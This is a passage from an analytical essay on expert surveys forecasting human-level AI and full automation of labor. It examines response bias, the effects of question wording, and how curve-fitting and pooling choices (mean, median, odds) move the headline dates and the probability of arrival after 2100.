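Enthusiasts for AI safety could have skewed the results, and Grace accepts that they are probably more likely to reply. But she notes that only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and that the median estimate of extinction risk is the same among people who had hardly thought about the subject. This comparison covers only estimates of risk, so it doesn't show that the predicted dates are equally unaffected.

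Even if all of those 10.3% were certain of HLMI by 2047, removing them would lower the probability for 2047 from 50% to 44% and raise the probability of arrival after 2100 from about 22% to about 25%. The real effect must be much smaller, because people with that interest are not all certain of early arrival, and a representative sample would include some of them.

Sceptics who declined to take part could matter more. Grace knows of a few researchers who refused because of their opinions. A very small informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10% of non-respondents, but she thinks this is unlikely. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link for explaining why they had declined. Twelve of the tens of thousands who received it used it, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

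If the 10% figure were correct, those people would be 8.5% of everyone invited in 2023. If they all gave no chance to arrival this century, including them would push the HLMI median back by about six years, to the early 2050s, and raise the probability of arrival after 2100 from about 22% to about 29%. This scenario is deliberately pessimistic, and some of the people who refuse on principle presumably expect AI soon. But a small group with extreme views can add about seven percentage points to the probability of arrival after 2100, nearly as much as the apparent rise of eight to ten points between the 2016 and 2023 rounds.

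### Region, gender and employer

Forecasts of HLMI differ more between researchers from different regions than between survey rounds. In 2016, the median forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 30 years away (2046) among respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 74 years away (2090) among those who had studied in North America, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. This 44-year gap is more than twice the change in the overall median between 2016 and 2024, so a sample's regional mix could in principle affect its median a great deal.

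In 2023 AI Impacts looked up details of many non-respondents to check whether the respondents were representative. People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who did reply again expected HLMI earlier than others. A representative sample would therefore have given a somewhat earlier date.

The correction is probably small. If, say, 40% of the people invited had studied in Asia, they would be 34% of respondents. Suppose they also gave arrival by 2047 a probability 20 percentage points higher than everyone else did. Restoring their share to 40% would raise the pooled probability by just over one point and make the median a year or two earlier.

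Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate. They made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their under-representation can affect the result even less. AI Impacts found that women expected less extreme outcomes from AI, both good and bad.

These checks cover characteristics found on a researcher's web page, such as gender, background and employer. They can't detect whether people interested in timelines were more likely to respond than people who matched them on those characteristics but were less interested. Comparing people who answered the first invitation with those who answered only after the last reminder would come closer, since reluctant respondents are the nearest available substitute for non-respondents.

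Many researchers at the companies building the most advanced models are missing for a different reason. They are never invited, because their companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts considers them probably under-represented. Payments and reminders cannot correct this, and the problem grows as the companies become more secretive.

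The absence of frontier staff most likely makes the dates later. Portfolio cites another expert panel whose median member expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. Company heads have commercial reasons to sound optimistic and may not speak for their researchers, but people who have seen unreleased systems also have information that other authors lack. Still, adding frontier staff would change the results little. If they should have been another 5% of the 2023 sample, and all of them were sure of HLMI by 2047, the probability for that year would rise from 50% to 52.5% and the probability of arrival after 2100 would fall by about one point. Their answers would be useful mainly if reported separately.

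### Replies to the wider criticism

Much of the public criticism of the series is about questions that don't ask for dates. For example, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its questions about human extinction. A flaw in those questions would not by itself make the median date for HLMI wrong.

A broader complaint, which does affect the dates, is that AI researchers know how to build AI systems but have no valid method for predicting when a machine will be able to do everything, so averaging their guesses gives a false impression of knowledge. In her reply, Grace largely concedes the premise, because experts' answers change with the wording of the question and differ so widely that individual respondents must on average be quite inaccurate. She adds that this leaves open whether the group's combined judgement is any good.

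Her defence is that policymakers already act on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are better than those of whoever makes the decision. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that need more careful study. By that standard, the move from 2061 to 2042 is worth taking seriously as a change in what researchers expect, because it is large and the list of venues stayed the same for the last part of it. An HLMI figure of 13% or 22% for arrival after 2100 deserves less trust, because it adds an analyst's extrapolation to the respondents' guesses.

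## How the wording of the question moves the answer

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts assigned respondents at random to the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years format, and asked some about HLMI and others about FAOL. The four resulting groups should have held much the same opinions on average, so any large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

### The raw answers

Adamczewski tabulated the 2023 answers as respondents gave them, before any curve fitting. The tables below show medians, with the range from the 15th to the 85th percentile in brackets.

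| Fixed-probabilities format: years until | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% probability | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| 50% probability | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| 90% probability | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |

| Fixed-years format: probability within | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
| 40 years | 50% (10% to 95%) | not asked |
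| 50 years | not asked | 10% (0% to 60%) |

Respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% and 90% likely gave median answers of 20 and 50 years. Those asked how likely HLMI was within 20 and 40 years gave median answers of 30% and 50%. Linear interpolation between the first group's medians gives a probability of about 77% at 40 years.

The change from HLMI to FAOL has a larger effect. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median wait for a 10% chance of FAOL was 40 years, twice the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI. The median wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, while at least 85% of the HLMI group gave 50 years or less. In the fixed-years format, at least half the FAOL group put the chance of FAOL within ten years at zero.

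### What each wording implies about arrival after 2100

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the corresponding medians from the first round. For HLMI they were 15, 40 and 100 years in one format and 1%, 10% and 30% in the other. For FAOL they were 50, 90 and 200 years, and 0%, 0.01% and 3%. (The paper on the same survey gives 100 years instead of 90.)

We can use these medians to estimate the typical respondent's probability of arrival after 2100 under each wording. The estimates below assume that the yearly chance of arrival is constant between the two stated points nearest 2100, and stays at that level if 2100 lies beyond the last point.

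| Question and format | Range the 2023 medians allow | Estimate for 2016 | Estimate for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 0% to 10% | 15% | 2% |
| HLMI, fixed years | 0% to 50% | 40% | 27% |
| FAOL, fixed probabilities | 10% to 50% | 55% | 34% |
| FAOL, fixed years | 0% to 90% | 94% | 83% |

Among similar researchers in a single year, the probability of arrival after 2100 ranges from about 2% to about 83%, depending on the question. The fixed-years figures are less reliable because they extrapolate at least 27 years beyond the last date in the questionnaire. Someone who expects progress to speed up after the 2060s would give a much lower probability of arrival after 2100.

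With the wording held constant, estimates of the probability of arrival after 2100 fall by 10 to 20 percentage points from 2016 to 2023. Part of this fall can be seen without extrapolation. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median year by which respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving moved from 2116 to 2073, so the typical respondent gave arrival after 2100 a probability of at least 10% in 2016 and at most 10% in 2023.

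The pooled curves seemed to show the opposite, a rise from about 13% to more than 20%. The raw answers make it more likely that this rise came from differences in method. They do not prove this, because the extremity of the most sceptical answers affects a pooled curve but not a median.

The wider list of venues in 2023 probably did not cause either pattern. Grace and colleagues compared authors from the two original conferences with authors from the added venues. The two groups' median dates differed by about a quarter of a year for HLMI and about six years for FAOL.

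### Naming years or giving probabilities

The comparison between formats is the cleanest of these experiments because the two versions ask about the same event in otherwise identical words. Grace and colleagues pooled the 2023 HLMI answers separately for each format, and the forecast probability reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years in the fixed-years group. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined median date moved between 2022 and 2023. But even the 34-year wait was slightly shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, and Grace and colleagues take this as evidence of a substantial shift towards earlier dates.

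*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found a similar effect in 2016. After adjusting for respondents' region, gender, seniority and citations, it estimated a roughly 30% shorter wait for HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format. The evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.044), but the same difference appeared in every forecasting question of the survey. AI Impacts had also seen it on most questions when it tested them on paid online workers, so the effect isn't limited to AI researchers.

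The wording also affects answers about ordinary events. Adamczewski gives the example of retail sales, a job that most respondents expected machines to be able to do fairly soon. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave a median probability of 90% that machines could do the job by 2073. In the fixed-probabilities format, which asked when the probability would reach 90%, more than 85% of respondents named a year before 2073.

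It is unclear why this happens. Respondents may anchor on the numbers they are shown, treating 10, 20 and 40 years as a hint about the range the researchers have in mind. Researchers could test this by giving some respondents a different set, such as 25, 50 and 100 years, and seeing whether the implied curve moved. AI Impacts has kept its horizons the same from round to round, and none of its published analyses isolates anchoring.

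Another possible cause is that doubt is easier to express in the fixed-years format, where a sceptic can type zero. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say when the probability will reach 90%, which suggests that it eventually will, and a sceptic has to reject that premise by typing "never".

Hardly anyone answered "never" in the survey by Grace and colleagues. They entered each "never" as 100,000,000 years, and the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, which is what four such answers among 875 respondents (0.5%) would produce. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which offered a "never" box, 16.5% ticked it for the 90% question, even though that survey's definition of HLMI was easier to meet. The samples were different, but the visible box probably explains much of the gap.

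Psychologists had documented differences between the two formats before AI Impacts used them, but had not established which gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts averages the two. Few respondents in either group may share the averaged view.

### Why HLMI and FAOL should arrive together

Jobs are made up of tasks, so the expected dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) should nearly coincide. In its account of the 2016 results, AI Impacts argues that HLMI logically cannot come before FAOL, since jobs are only some of the things people do. On that view, FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. Survey respondents instead rated FAOL much less likely, with 2023 median probabilities of arrival within 20 years of 2% for FAOL and 30% for HLMI. In 2016, the medians were 0.01% and 10%, a thousandfold difference.

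Each person answered only one of the two questions, so no one had to contradict themselves to produce the gap. But chance is not a plausible explanation for such a gap between random groups of 774 and 1,714 people. In the 2023 pooled forecasts, even single jobs come later than HLMI, with machines able to do every task before they can do the work of a surgeon or an AI researcher.

### Explanations for the gap

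Because respondents were randomly assigned, we can tell that the FAOL questions lead people to give later dates, but not which part of the questions is responsible. The noun, the preceding questions and the assumption about scientific progress all differ, and Grace and colleagues did not test them separately. In the December 2024 round, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts again suggested only that definitions and question set-ups may contribute.

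Only the HLMI question rules out major disruptions to science, so FAOL respondents may have given later dates to allow for them. On average, respondents gave HLMI an 18.3% chance of arriving within ten years and FAOL a 6.0% chance. But the assumption could account for the whole difference only if researchers saw roughly a two-in-three chance of a major disruption to science within a decade.

*high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee, considers this explanation unlikely for another reason, which is that most respondents probably do not read the questions closely enough to notice the missing assumption. The assumption could still account for a small part of the gap. Adding the same sentence to the FAOL question for half the sample would show how much.

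**The questions about particular jobs.** Naming an occupation that will be among the last to go, just before dating FAOL, may fix respondents' attention on the hardest case. In 2016 the medians for that last occupation were 50, 100 and 200 years, almost the same as for FAOL. The two also moved together later. Between 2022 and 2023, in the fixed-probabilities format, the wait for the last occupation fell by about 32 years and the wait for FAOL by about 38, compared with 12 for HLMI. (These are averages that leave out the most extreme answers, and the first two are imprecise.)

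Full automation is complete only when the last job is automated, so this pattern is compatible with careful thought. It is unclear why people asked about "every task" don't also think of the hardest one. The former employee suggests in the post that they base their idea of a task on the survey's 39 narrow examples, such as folding laundry, of which each respondent saw four. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

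For this to work, respondents must have seen the examples before the HLMI question. The post says they did, but the 2016 paper's outline of the questionnaire lists the narrow tasks well after HLMI. AI Impacts chose each person's four examples at random, so the existing data could help settle whether the examples matter. If they do, people who drew easy ones should have given earlier HLMI dates than people who drew hard ones. The post proposes this comparison but does not carry it out.

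Physical work cannot explain the whole gap between the dates for tasks and jobs, even if respondents think of tasks as purely mental and of jobs as including manual work. They give a later date for the automation of AI research than for HLMI, although AI research involves little manual skill. When asked in 2023 to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers).

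A better explanation, and the former employee's best guess, is that a "task" sounds narrow and well specified, whereas a job also includes vague, unwritten responsibilities. Respondents may not have thought of choosing a research direction or calming a frightened patient as tasks. This would explain why they expect the job of AI researcher to be automated so late. It would also mean that many of them answered the HLMI question with a lower standard in mind than the definition sets.

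Respondents were told to ignore adoption, but "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without human workers, so some may have added decades for laws, customs and employers' reluctance. Sarma and colleagues read the question that way, and a respondent hurrying through a 15-minute survey could easily do the same. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi thinks the gap would make sense if respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job, and he asks for follow-up questions to check whether they did.

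These explanations can all be partly true. The evidence favours the explanation that "task" and "job" mean different things, and the questions about particular occupations probably add to the effect. But this is an inference from other answers in the survey, and no experiment has changed one feature of the questions at a time.

### Is there a stable opinion behind the answers?

These effects may mean that most researchers have no settled forecast and make one up when asked. Grace and colleagues accept that the answers are less likely to be accurate if seemingly unimportant changes to the question affect them greatly. They cite a more extreme case from a study of existential risk, in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question included examples of low-probability events. Adamczewski notes that a purist might describe expert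 opinion on timelines as "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

The other reading is that each wording brings out part of a real opinion. Answers show the same patterns under different wordings, which we would not expect if they were pure improvisation. Between 2016 and 2023, the medians moved earlier in all four groups. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median wait for an even chance fell by 20 years for both definitions, from 40 to 20 years for HLMI and from 90 to 70 for FAOL. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia also gave earlier dates than those who had studied in North America under both definitions. For FAOL, the pooled medians were 104 years away for the Asia group and 169 for the North America group.

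This evidence is a reason to trust comparisons between answers to the same wording much more than the dates themselves. A researcher may have a fair sense that human-level AI is closer than it was, or closer than colleagues think, without having a reliable way to turn that into a year. The probability of arrival after 2100 is even less reliable, because few people have a reason to think about it outside a survey, and none of these surveys includes a direct question about it.

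thezvi takes 2047, the date for tasks, as what researchers think. He regards 2116, the date for jobs, as meaningless except for comparison with other rounds, because he finds it absurd that machines could outdo people at everything for 69 years without being able to take over every job. He is right that the two dates conflict, but the conflict doesn't show which one is wrong. He assumes that researchers think more clearly about tasks, though the FAOL group had at least worked through several concrete jobs before answering.

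A third estimate gives the earlier date some support. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, close to the 24 years of the pooled HLMI forecast and far from the 93 years for FAOL. But Grace and colleagues point out that no particular share of areas has to reach human level before machines can do everything. The last few areas could take far longer than the median one, and people are led to consider those areas when they answer the FAOL question.

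The former AI Impacts employee considers forecasts for the next century so unreliable that an FAOL date of 2116 amounts to "maybe never". *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* therefore leaves open whether the median researcher thinks AGI is achievable in the foreseeable future. The post suggests asking some people both questions. If the same person gave dates 70 years apart, an interviewer could ask why, and would learn more than from surveying separate groups again.

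### Which date gets quoted

Readers of the wider literature rarely learn that the 2023 survey produced two dates, one for HLMI and one for FAOL. Adamczewski checked the first 20 works that Google Scholar lists as citing the survey's preprint. Seven reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

The audit is small, and it covered only works selected by Google's ranking. The preprint's abstract gives both dates, so anyone who read it saw the later one. Citing only the earlier date may have been reasonable, since the definition of HLMI is closer to what most people mean by AGI. But readers of the six saw only that date, even though the survey's other pooled curve puts more than half the probability after 2100. Adamczewski proposes merging the two sets of answers into a single headline forecast, which moves the median to 2073.

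## How thousands of answers become one curve

Grace and colleagues published a median of 2047 from the 2023 survey, and Adamczewski proposes a merged median of 2073 from the same survey. Each date comes from a calculation with several steps, and the analyst has to choose a method at each step. Some of these choices barely change the result, while others can move the 80% year by centuries.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

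Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers, then take the mean of these curves at each year, giving the two question formats equal weight.

A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape k, which mainly controls how slowly the curve starts, and a scale θ, which stretches it over time. The probability of arrival within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, integrated from 0 to t/θ,

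where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%.

The median HLMI answers in the fixed-probabilities format were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years comes close to these answers, giving probabilities of about 10%, 50% and 88% that HLMI arrives by those dates. The curve also gives a probability of about 3% that it arrives after 2100, which the questionnaire didn't cover.

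That last figure depends on how gamma curves behave at late dates. The yearly chance of arrival eventually settles near 1/θ, about 6% here, so the probability that AI still hasn't arrived falls at a steady rate toward zero. A gamma curve therefore can't represent the view that AI which hasn't come by 2080 probably never will. Epoch AI, a research organisation that has reviewed many timeline forecasts, warns that the values it interpolated from gamma curves have "an important subjective component" and may not capture what the forecasters believe.

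### Why the choice of curve matters little

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually misses at least one of three answers, so the analyst needs a rule for deciding which miss is smallest. Let p be the probability a respondent stated for a date and q the curve's probability for the same date. The two candidate rules, each summed over the three points, are:

- squared error = Σ (p − q)²
- log loss = −Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

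AI Impacts' analyses minimise the squared error. By that measure, raising a stated 90% to 99.98%, as in the bad fit described earlier, adds about as much error as raising a stated 50% to 60%. But the first change distorts the respondent's belief far more. The respondent gave odds of 9 to 1 in favour of arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve multiplies those odds by 777, according to Adamczewski. Log loss, measured relative to a perfect fit, penalises the first error about 26 times as heavily as the second.

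Squared error gives little weight to misses near 0% and 100%, so the fitting procedure tends to match two of the three answers and miss the third badly. In the badly fitted examples Adamczewski examined, the missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% one. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. Since the 90% answer is usually the one nearest 2100, this could have seriously distorted the late tail of the curve.

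The choice of fitting method hardly affects the pooled result. Adamczewski found that using log loss or other standard families of curves changed the result as little as using curves that pass through all three points. He had developed the latter himself, and a paid service offers them, so he had no obvious reason to play down their effect.

He suggests the errors have little influence because most of the fits are acceptable, but admits he doesn't fully understand why, since the errors are not random. Averaging explains part of it. If 15% of the curves were ten percentage points too high in the same year, the pooled probability for that year would be only 1.5 points too high.

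Other processing details have similarly small effects. The 2022 HLMI median changed from 2059 to 2060 between publications, which Grace and colleagues attribute to small changes in the code and better data cleaning.

### Mean and median pooling

Suppose five people give probabilities of 100%, 100%, 95%, 90% and 10% for arrival by 2100. The mean is 79%, which leaves 21% for after 2100. The median of the same answers is 95%, which leaves 5%, about a quarter as much.

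Nearly all of the difference comes from the fifth person, who contributes 18 of the mean's 21 points. If this person raised their probability of arrival by 2100 from 10% to 90%, the mean probability of arrival after 2100 would fall from 21% to 5%, while the median would stay at 5%. A median therefore summarizes the typical opinion well but is a poor measure of how much doubt the group holds.

These examples combine the probabilities people give for a given year. An analyst could instead combine the years people give for a given probability, but taking the mean of those years doesn't work because a few answers are enormous. In the 2023 data, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70 years and about 85% of answers were 200 years or less.

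The median gives the same curve whether one combines respondents' probabilities for each year or their years for each probability. For example, the median probability for 2060 is at least 50% exactly when at least half the respondents reach 50% by 2060, which is also when the median year for reaching 50% is 2060 or earlier. The same holds for any other year and probability. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for this convenience, and he rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

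In the 2023 data, the median-pooled curve starts below the mean-pooled curve and later rises above it, for both definitions and for all four occupations that every FAOL respondent dated. Most respondents give the next few years a very low probability, but a minority give them a high one, which raises the mean. In later years, a minority of doubters lowers the mean. The median-pooled curve is therefore steeper, with more of its probability in the middle decades and less at both ends.

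The effect is strongest for FAOL. In 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves give very low probabilities. In 2080 and 2100, the curves form one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, with fewer in between. By 2500, most are close to 100%, but enough remain low to keep the mean well below the median. The HLMI answers are also lopsided, but they never form two clusters.

### The geometric mean of odds

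Some forecasting researchers prefer a third method, which averages odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 90% means odds of 9. To pool n forecasts, the analyst multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to extreme forecasts than the ordinary mean does. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% and 10%, and 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% for the first pair to 5.05% for the second, although one forecast is ten times lower. The geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. This larger drop is appropriate if the forecaster has good evidence for 0.1% rather than 1%, but not if people type 0.1% when they just mean "very unlikely".

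In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson applied the method to the forecasts in Epoch AI's review. He fitted a gamma curve to each forecast and pooled the curves by their odds. The pooled curve had a median of 2043, with an 89% probability of arrival by 2100 and 11% after 2100. He found that the review's own method gave fairly similar results.

The method fails on the AI Impacts data because of answers of exactly 0% and 100%. A probability of 0% means odds of zero, and multiplying by zero makes the pooled probability zero regardless of the other answers. One answer of 100% means infinite odds and makes the pooled probability 100%. If both are present, the result is undefined. In the five-person example, the two people who are certain would determine the result, and the fifth person's 90% probability of later arrival would have no effect. Many respondents typed 0% or 100%, and many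 fitted curves come so close to those values that a computer rounds them to 0% or 100%.

One can fix the calculation by capping extreme answers, for instance by treating answers above 99% as 99% and answers below 1% as 1%, but the result then depends largely on the caps. For the five people above, the probability of arrival after 2100 is about 3% with caps at 0.1% and 99.9%, about 8% with caps at 1% and 99%, and about 21% with caps at 10% and 90%.

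The last of these is the same as the ordinary mean, and Adamczewski finds roughly the same correspondence in the survey data, where using the ordinary mean is like pooling odds while refusing to believe any forecast below 10% or above 90%. He considers that extreme distrust, given that half the respondents were explicitly asked for the years by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance. But a good deal of distrust may be reasonable when people answer a survey quickly, about a subject most of them have not studied.

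### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski's headline curve differs from the published HLMI curve in two important ways. It merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving each question equal weight, and it uses the median instead of the mean. It also uses his exact-fitting curves, which make little difference. He graphs the effects of these choices but tabulates only the starting points and the final result, so readers can easily attribute the whole change to just one choice.

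We can estimate the missing step because the mean of a merged group is the average of the two groups' means. The third row below shows this estimate. For that row and the final column, we assume that the yearly chance of arrival is constant between the published points and stays at its last value after them.

| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% | Probability after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | about 23% |
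| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | about 54% |
| Merged, mean (estimate) | about 2036 | about 2075 | around 2300 | about 39% |
| Merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | about 22% |

Merging the HLMI and FAOL answers accounts for essentially all of the later median. It moves the 50% year from 2047 to about 2075, and switching to the median then moves it back by about two years. This agrees with Adamczewski's remark that his methods give median years very similar to the published ones when he analyses HLMI and FAOL separately.

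Merging the questions raises the probability of arrival after 2100 by about 16 percentage points, because the FAOL answers are so much later, and pooling by the median instead of the mean lowers it by about 17. The final figure is close to the original one by coincidence. An analyst who merged the questions but kept the mean would report almost 40%.

*Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post that publicised the reanalysis, is right about the median. But the reanalysis reaches 80% seven years earlier than the HLMI curve, so it does not also put more probability in the next century.

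The FAOL curve's 80% point, the year 2843, is probably a correct reading of a nearly flat curve, though it looks like a misprint. The main text of the paper by Grace and colleagues gives only the 10% and 50% years, and its graph stops at about 2200, so the date rests on Adamczewski's recalculation. That recalculation puts the 50% year at 2110 instead of the paper's 2116, a difference he does not explain. The late date fits his observation that the mean is still far below the median in 2500. It also fits the raw answers, in which at least 15% of the FAOL respondents in the fixed-years format gave a probability of zero even for 50 years ahead.

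These zeros are also a reason not to take the date seriously. Three answers of zero fit any curve that starts rising late enough, whether in the 2200s or the 4000s, so the fitting rule's choice among those curves is arbitrary. The pooled curve rises by an average of one percentage point every 24 years between 2110 and 2843, so handling these respondents slightly differently could move the 80% year by a century or more.

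The case for merging the HLMI and FAOL answers is that both questions seem to describe nearly the same event, and that AI Impacts itself described its 2022 HLMI forecast as "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers. Adamczewski adds that AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ systematically, so anyone who objects to merging in principle should also object to the 2047 figure.

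The objection to merging is that the resulting median, 2073, falls between two groups of answers and may represent neither. The FAOL date is the better guide to respondents' opinion if most of them misunderstood "task", and the HLMI date is better if the occupation questions misled them. Averaging the two is sensible for someone who can't tell which happened. Adamczewski is moderately confident that merging is an improvement, and recommends quoting two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single median.

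### Doubt within a person and disagreement between people

A mean-pooled curve doesn't show whether individuals are unsure or disagree with each other. A 20% chance that human-level AI won't arrive by 2100 could come from ten people who each put the chance at 20%, or from eight who are certain it will arrive by then and two who are certain it won't.

For any one year, the total variation can be split exactly into doubt and disagreement. If the mean probability is m, the total variation is m(1 − m). It equals the average of each person's p(1 − p), which measures doubt, plus the variance of p across people, which measures disagreement. In the five-person example, doubt contributes 0.046 and disagreement 0.120 to a total of 0.166, so disagreement accounts for almost three-quarters of the variation.

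In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) similarly divided the variation in answers from 339 experts who respond to monthly questions about AI. Across all the questions that let panelists express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from each person's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between people. The questions covered subjects such as electricity use, drug discovery and benchmark scores, so this split may not apply to dates for human-level AI.

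The AI Impacts answers suggest that it is roughly right for HLMI. In the fixed-years format, the median probability of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, and the middle 70% of answers ranged from 10% to 95%. If the answers are evenly spread between those published percentiles, disagreement between respondents accounts for a little over 40% of the variation. The share must be much higher for FAOL in 2100, where the fitted curves cluster at the two extremes.

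Some of the apparent disagreement in the pooled data comes from the questionnaire. Respondents who would have agreed gave different answers because they saw different wordings. Researchers may also underestimate how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% answered "A lot", while 44% answered "Not much".

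The published graphs may give the same impression. The band around the pooled curve is a 95% confidence interval for the mean, which shows how much the average would probably change with another sample of the same size. It is narrow because the sample is large. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph, so he shows the middle half of the curves instead. For the merged question, that half runs from 1% to 60% in 2048 and from 25% to 100% in 2103.

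The survey did not ask about 2103, and most of the certainty in that last figure must come from the curves fitted to the answers. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities format could not give a probability above 90%. In the fixed-years format, no more than about 15% gave HLMI a probability above 95% at the longest horizon, and no more than about 15% gave FAOL a probability above 60%. At most 7% or 8% of the merged sample can therefore have entered 100% for the last date they were asked about. For the rest, the 100% comes from a smooth curve through their answers, which is almost at 100% by 2103. A commenter on the forum post took the figure to mean that at least a quarter of the experts are 100% sure of full automation by 2103, and doubted that such people were really experts. The post's author agreed that they must be overconfident.

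### Whose belief is the late tail?

Murphy and colleagues describe their pooled distributions as the outcomes predicted by "the average expert". There is a good argument for treating a mean-pooled tail as a belief in this sense. If an official trusted all the researchers equally, with no way to tell which were right, and adopted the forecast of one picked at random, the expected probability of arrival after 2100 would equal the mean. The 23% for HLMI would then be a reasonable belief for the official, even if no researcher holds it. Grace and colleagues also note that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other fields.

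The pooled tail can badly misrepresent what researchers think, though. None of the five people in the example assigns a probability close to 21% to arrival after 2100. The FAOL figure of about 54% falls between the two clusters, where there are few respondents. The merged curves combine answers to two questions, but each respondent saw only one of them, so no respondent can have endorsed a merged curve.

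Median pooling does not solve this problem. Each point on the curve is the median of the experts' probabilities for that year. The expert who gives the median probability for 2048 may give one of the highest or lowest for 2103, so the whole curve may not resemble any one expert's forecast. Adamczewski acknowledges that "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, because no expert answered a question about either year.

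The official's reasoning holds despite these objections because it doesn't require anyone to hold the average view. Its weakness is that it treats all respondents as equally trustworthy. A zero typed in a hurry counts as much as one based on years of thought, and such answers have a large effect in the late tail. In Adamczewski's merged data, a quarter of the individual curves are at 25% or lower in 2103. Those respondents contribute at least 19 percentage points to the mean probability of later arrival, about half of the estimated total.

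## The Forecasting Research Institute's panels of 2022 and 2026

Unlike AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about 2100 directly, first in a tournament in 2022 and then in a survey of a standing panel in 2026. From 2022 to 2026, the superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2050 roughly doubled, from 20.5% to about 44%, while their probability of arrival after 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%. Both comparisons use unusual questions, though, about whether particular people will say that AGI exists.

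### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast long-term threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timeline results with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but a later announcement by the institute lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

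Participants worked in teams, went through four stages of discussion and could revise their forecasts until 31 October. The rules encouraged accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants therefore probably thought more about their answers than respondents to a 15-minute survey would. Their answers are also less independent, since people who have argued with one another for months may end up with similar numbers.

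In one question, panelists estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2012–2013 survey, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The table gives the median answer for each year.

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 25.2% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 15% |
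| Domain experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% | 13% |

Interpolating between 2050 and 2100 puts the year when the probability of arrival reaches 50% between 2070 and 2077 for the superforecasters and between 2053 and 2056 for all experts. These median dates are about two decades apart, but the groups' probabilities of arrival after 2100 differ by only ten percentage points. Hadshar notes that superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament.

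Fewer than half the superforecasters and fewer than a fifth of the experts answered the Bostrom question. With 15 answers, the median is the eighth in order of size, and one more reply could move it a long way if the answers on either side of it are far apart. The domain experts' 87% is the median of five answers.

Experts might dispute for years whether AGI exists, and naming a judge settles in advance who decides. But the forecast then depends on Bostrom's opinion as well as on the technology, and one team gave the difficulty of convincing him as a reason for a low number. Bostrom was born in 1973, so he would be 77 in 2050 and 127 in 2100. The superforecasters put 54% of their probability between those two dates, so they presumably ignored his lifespan and treated the question as being about AGI.

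### How stable was the superforecasters' 25%?

The institute also asked the participants about advanced AI in other ways. In the tournament, they estimated when a single AI system would first pass four tests:

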